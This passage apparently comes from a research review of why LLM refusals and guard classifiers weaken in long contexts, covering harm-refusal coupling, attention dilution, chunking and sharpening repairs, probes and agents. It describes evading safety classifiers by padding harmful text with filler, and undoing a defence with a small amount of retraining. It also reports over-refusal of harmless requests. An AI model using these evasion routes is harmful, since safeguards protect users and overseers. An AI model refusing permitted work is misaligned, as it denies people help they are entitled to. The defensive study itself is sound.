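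Chua and colleagues instead try to connect harm detection to refusal. Their fine-tuning measures how closely a vector aligns with the harm direction (p_harm) and the refusal direction (p_ref). For a harmful prompt, the loss includes

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the alignment that training aims for. If m is 0.3, p_harm is 0.4 and p_ref is 0.1, the harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.2, so training pushes up refusal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive alignment with either direction. The team apply the same rule while the model is writing its reply, since some attacks hide the harm until then.

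This formula only trains both signals to be high on the same prompts and doesn't require detected harm to lead to refusal. After training, however, the two directions were more similar in the trained layers, and prompts from the two attack families that had suppressed only one signal now activated both.

The table shows the average success rate of four attacks and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same examples without the coupling loss.

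| | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks succeed | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks succeed | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Coupling | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for much of the drop in attack success. The greater benefit of coupling is that it reduces refusals of harmless requests, which ordinary fine-tuning greatly increases. Average scores on general abilities hardly changed.

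The protection is easy to remove for anyone who can retrain the model, since about 160 harmful training examples were enough to undo it. Chua's team also did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, so their success rates come from a less demanding test than that of Coalson and Hong, who tuned some attacks against the defended models.

Coupling helped least against the family of attacks that suppresses both signals. Their success rates fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen, and the trained models still represented the prompts as harmless. Chua and colleagues explain that their method can strengthen a harm signal but not create one. They suggest including such prompts when computing the two directions, so that the model has a signal to strengthen.

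## Safety classifiers on long and on repeated text

Many services supplement a chat model's own refusals with a guard model, a separate classifier that reads a prompt or a reply and labels it safe or unsafe. Developers train and test guard models almost entirely on short texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measures how well they work on long ones. Its main test uses neutral filler, with no series of examples to imitate and no long run of one word, so it comes close to isolating the effect of dilution.

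### Neutral text and repeated text

The team took short passages, already labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 safety benchmarks and placed each one inside Wikipedia text, for a total length of 256 to 32,768 words. To keep harmful material out of the filler, they discarded every stretch that any of several guard models flagged. They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, which gives the paper's count of 15.

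In this set, the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of the words as the text gets longer, so a drop in detection could come from either the length or the smaller share. A second set therefore repeats the harmful passage until it fills the whole length. These are the average detection rates for the 13 models, in the strict setting where there was a choice.

| Harmful texts detected | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change (percentage points) |
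|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Passage repeated to full length | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

Accuracy on safe passages changed by only about one point on average. Long texts evidently push guard models' verdicts towards "safe" rather than making them erratic in general.

Detection fell 17.9 points on repeated text, which had no dilution. Subtracting this from the 50.9 points lost in neutral text leaves 33.0, so dilution accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss if the effects of length and dilution add up. Repetition might itself help or hurt detection, so the repeated set doesn't isolate the effect of length. Long texts made of many different harmful passages would separate length from repetition, but the paper has no such set. A repeated passage, like a looping sentence, should not produce false sinks, though.

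Some of the loss with length has simple causes. WildGuard, which detected almost nothing at the longest setting, is built on Mistral 7B, and 32,768 words don't fit in that model's window of about 32,000 tokens. About 40% of WildGuard's outputs at this length had no readable verdict, and the team counted these as errors. Across the 13 models, an average of about 7% of outputs were unreadable, too few to explain the overall drop.

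The most robust model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, whose score fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. It inherits the learned sink values of gpt-oss, but it differs from the other models in so many ways that its robustness is weak evidence about sinks.

General chat models have the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters to pick out the harmful sentences in a numbered list. As the researchers added harmless sentences to the list, the models found a smaller share of the harmful ones.

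### What the softmax predicts

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, work out how much attention a passage keeps as other text grows. For one kind of surrounding text, the result is

attention on the passage = g / (g + d × e^(−Δ))

where g is the number of tokens in the passage, d is the number of other tokens, and Δ is how much higher the passage's tokens score than the rest. (Their version leaves out g, as if the passage were a single token.) This table gives the result for a passage of 100 tokens.

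| Other tokens | Attention if Δ = 3 | Attention if Δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 93% | 99.6% |
| 4,000 | 33% | 91% |
| 32,000 | 6% | 56% |

Dilution is therefore severe only when the gap is small. Gao and colleagues measured the gap in the heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses to retrieve information. It was about 7 to 10 over a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 over passages on the same topic as the question. In one of their tests, replacing the first tenth of the filler with related passages caused 58% as much accuracy loss as replacing all of it.

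In *LongGuard*, detection of harmful passages was about 2 to 4 points higher in neutral text on the same topic than in random text, the opposite of what we would expect from that reasoning. This is probably because a guard model is trained to detect harm, so a neutral article on the same topic does not compete with the harmful passage the way a wrong answer competes with a right one. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the model sensitive to risk.

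Detection also depended on where the passage was in the text. At 16,000 words, position changed the detection rate for prompts by about 31 points on average, even though the passage made up the same share of the text. The formula has no term for position, so a full explanation has to include how attention heads score tokens at different distances.

### From attention to the verdict

In six of the guard models, the team measured attention from the last input token, where the model produces its verdict. As the neutral text grew 128-fold from shortest to longest, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of only 3.0 to 5.1, so the heads were fairly resistant to dilution.

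The attention that the harmful passage lost went to the filler. The share on everything else, including the start token and the fixed template around the text, fell slightly in most models, so growing attention sinks did not cause the loss. When the harmful passage filled the whole text, its share of attention rose as the text got longer.

The next measurement was the margin between the two possible verdicts:

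margin = logit of "unsafe" − logit of "safe"

If the logit for "unsafe" is 4 and the logit for "safe" is 2, the margin is 2, and "unsafe" is about seven times as likely as "safe". If the margin falls below zero, the verdict changes to "safe". When harmful passages were placed in neutral text, the average margin fell in all six models as the text got longer. When the passage was repeated, the margin stayed steady or rose slightly in most of the models.

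Attention, margin and detection could all fall together just because each depends on length. To check this, the team computed partial correlations across the 48 combinations of six models and eight lengths. Partial correlations measure how closely two quantities vary together once their shared trend with length is removed.

| Link | Correlation | After accounting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
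| Margin and detection | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and detection | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These figures are less informative than they look. The second link holds almost by definition, because a positive margin is an "unsafe" verdict. After accounting for length, much of the remaining variation is between models, so the first link may arise partly because some guard models both attend more to harmful passages and have larger margins. The paper describes the correlations as consistent with the proposed chain, not as proof of it.

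### The heads that read the passage

The attention on harmful passages was concentrated in a few heads. To find the most selective ones, the team compared attention per token:

selectivity = (attention on the passage / its length) ÷ (attention on the filler / its length)

If a passage of 100 tokens gets 10% of a head's attention and 10,000 tokens of filler get 50%, the selectivity is 20. The team kept the 5% of heads that ranked highest across all lengths. Most of these heads were 40 to 70% of the way through the network.

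In the guard models, these heads look like general retrieval heads that safety training strengthened. Heads ranked similarly in the guards and in the general models that developers trained them from, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.96, but in the guards the leading heads held a larger share of the attention on the passage. The paper reports no induction scores for these heads, so it is unknown whether they overlap with induction heads.

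Two interventions tested the mechanism on harmful passages in texts of 8,000 words or more. The first changed which part of the text was visible. The six models detected 47.8% of the passages when the whole text was visible, 70.2% when only the harmful passage was visible, and 24.0% when only an equal amount of random filler was visible. The last figure is surprisingly high, since the harmful passage was hidden. Those detections may be false alarms, or the filler tokens may already have contained information from the harmful passage.

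The second intervention multiplied the selected heads' attention to the passage by 2, 4 or 8 and rescaled the weights to sum to one. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change to random heads lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

This is good evidence that neutral text causes misses and that the selected heads affect the verdict. It is still an inference that these heads' loss of attention causes *most* of the misses, because even the eightfold boost recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler did. The test also covered only harmful passages, and extra attention to a harmless passage might push the verdict towards "unsafe" as well.

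### Two repairs and their false alarms

The simpler repair, chunking, splits a text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each, and raises an alarm if any piece is unsafe. The other repair sharpens attention in the selected heads by dividing their scores by a number below 1. Dividing by 0.5 doubles every gap between scores, which in the earlier example would raise the passage's share of attention from 6% to 56%. Unlike the boost in the experiment, sharpening doesn't require knowing where the harmful passage is.

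Both repairs look up their settings by text length and keep any "unsafe" verdict from the original model. The table shows the average improvement on five sets of long texts. The measure is detection rate for two sets and F1, which also penalises false alarms, for the other three.

| Guard model | Detection at 256 words | Detection at 32,768 words | Gain from chunking (points) | Gain from sharpening (points) |
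|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 14.5% | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 25.1% | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78.1% | 16.9% | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 50.3% | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 33.5% | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0% | 32.4% | +22.7 | +6.2 |

The gains averaged 22 points for chunking and 13 for sharpening, but they differed widely between models. Part of the gain came from getting readable verdicts. Without chunking, YuFeng-XGuard detected only 10.6% of prompts with many harmful examples, because 88% of its outputs were unreadable. Chunking raised detection to 100%, which accounts for about 3 of the 22 points.

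On the longest texts, chunking processed 2.9 times as many tokens as one run of the original model, and sharpening processed 1.8 times as many. The more serious problem is that both methods raise more false alarms. On the main test set, the original models flagged 16.9% of safe texts, and this rose to 21.9% with sharpening and 29.4% with chunking.

Chunking has this problem because every piece is another chance for a mistake. If each piece had an independent false alarm rate of f, a text with N pieces would have a rate of

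1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at 0.5%, this gives 27% for 64 pieces and 92% for 512. The measured rates on the longest texts, before the settings were chosen using the lookup table, were 34.9% for 64 pieces and 75.5% for 512. Guard models had already screened the filler, so ordinary text might trigger more alarms. Chunking could also miss harm that becomes clear only when someone reads distant parts of a text together.

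Sharpening works only on open models, and it probably matters which heads are sharpened. When Gao and colleagues sharpened attention in Llama-3.1-8B without selecting heads, accuracy on questions about long texts fell, even though the sharpening was mild (they divided the attention scores by 0.9). They suggest the model had learned to work with unsharpened attention. Chen and colleagues argue that selecting heads avoids disturbing those that rely on attention sinks. This is plausible, but they did not test a guard model with every head sharpened for comparison.

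### The same problem in a simpler detector

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports dilution in small probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal vectors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The long prompts were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All the probes scored each token but combined the scores differently.

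| How the probe combines scores | Training texts | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | Short | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | Short | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any 10 tokens | Short | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average | Short and long | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores over a long text almost completely dilutes a short harmful request. If 100 tokens score +10 and 900,000 score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless text, while the highest-scoring window still scores +10. Using that window's score fixed nearly all of the dilution problem without adding long texts to the training data, which would have made training 22 times as expensive. But some probes that used the single highest-scoring token instead of a window raised false alarms on 44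 to 82% of long harmless prompts.

All the probes read Gemini's vectors, so the information about harm was still in those vectors, and the averaging lost it. If other chat models also keep this information in long contexts, a diluted classifier verdict does not imply that the chat model has stopped detecting the harm.

### Agents with long contexts

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) directly tested refusals in four models acting as agents with simulated tools. They gave the models harmful and harmless tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random tokens, fiction or encyclopedia articles.

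Refusal rates changed differently across models, whereas they should have fallen in all of them if dilution simply hid the harm. GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% (the paper's abstract and results give different figures). GPT-5's rate stayed high, and DeepSeek-V3.1's dipped slightly before rising sharply near the limit of its context window.

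The models also became worse at the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero, so a Grok agent that no longer refused probably could not have done much harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. They used the models through commercial interfaces, which may add their own filters, and could not measure attention.

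*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions that rest on a false premise. Claude Haiku refused to answer 0% of them at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. A rising refusal rate in a long context can therefore mean that a model is failing at the task rather than becoming safer.

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) do propose dilution as a cause in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They tested how often 11 image-reading models refused harmful requests with and without tools, such as one for zooming in. All 11 refused less often with tools. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, failed to refuse 25.5% of requests with tools and 20.8% without. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common with each extra tool call, and repeating the original request and image just before the answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average.

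Both results could have causes other than dilution. A model that recognises a harmful request may refuse at once and never call a tool, which alone would produce the first pattern. The reminder might help because it is recent, just as a refusal helps when it comes at the end of a long prompt. A third experiment counts somewhat against dilution. Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, which should have kept at least that part of the request prominent. The failure rate was about 34% with either tool.

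The paper's other proposal, that tools shift the model's focus to describing the image, fits the results at least as well. Even among refusals, 52% began by summarising the image when models had tools, compared with about 19% when they didn't. An answer that begins with a description may be more likely to continue as a helpful one.

### Could dilution explain lost refusals in long conversations?

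TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support* quotes OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that an updated model was, by OpenAI's measure, over 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further changes for risks that emerge over time.

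Dilution could explain some of these failures without sinks or induction heads. When Chen and colleagues used real chats as filler, average detection in the six guard models fell from 68.7% to 27.3%. A chat model could similarly miss a warning sign from a hundred messages ago, or safety instructions at the start, which *Constitutional adapters* found to be less effective in longer contexts.

Dilution is a less convincing explanation when the harmful request is the latest message, because the model is answering that request and doesn't have to find it in unrelated text. Dai and Patel's experiments also count against dilution, because harmful and harmless examples had opposite effects in two models, although both lengthen the prompt. Real conversations also contain the model's earlier replies, and the model may continue their pattern.

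An experiment on an open chat model could measure how much dilution contributes to lost refusals. A researcher would put harmless conversations of increasing length before the same harmful request and track the harm signal and the refusal direction. If both weakened, and increasing attention to the request restored the refusal, dilution would be the likely cause. If the harm signal held steady while refusals disappeared, the failure would be between detecting harm and refusing.
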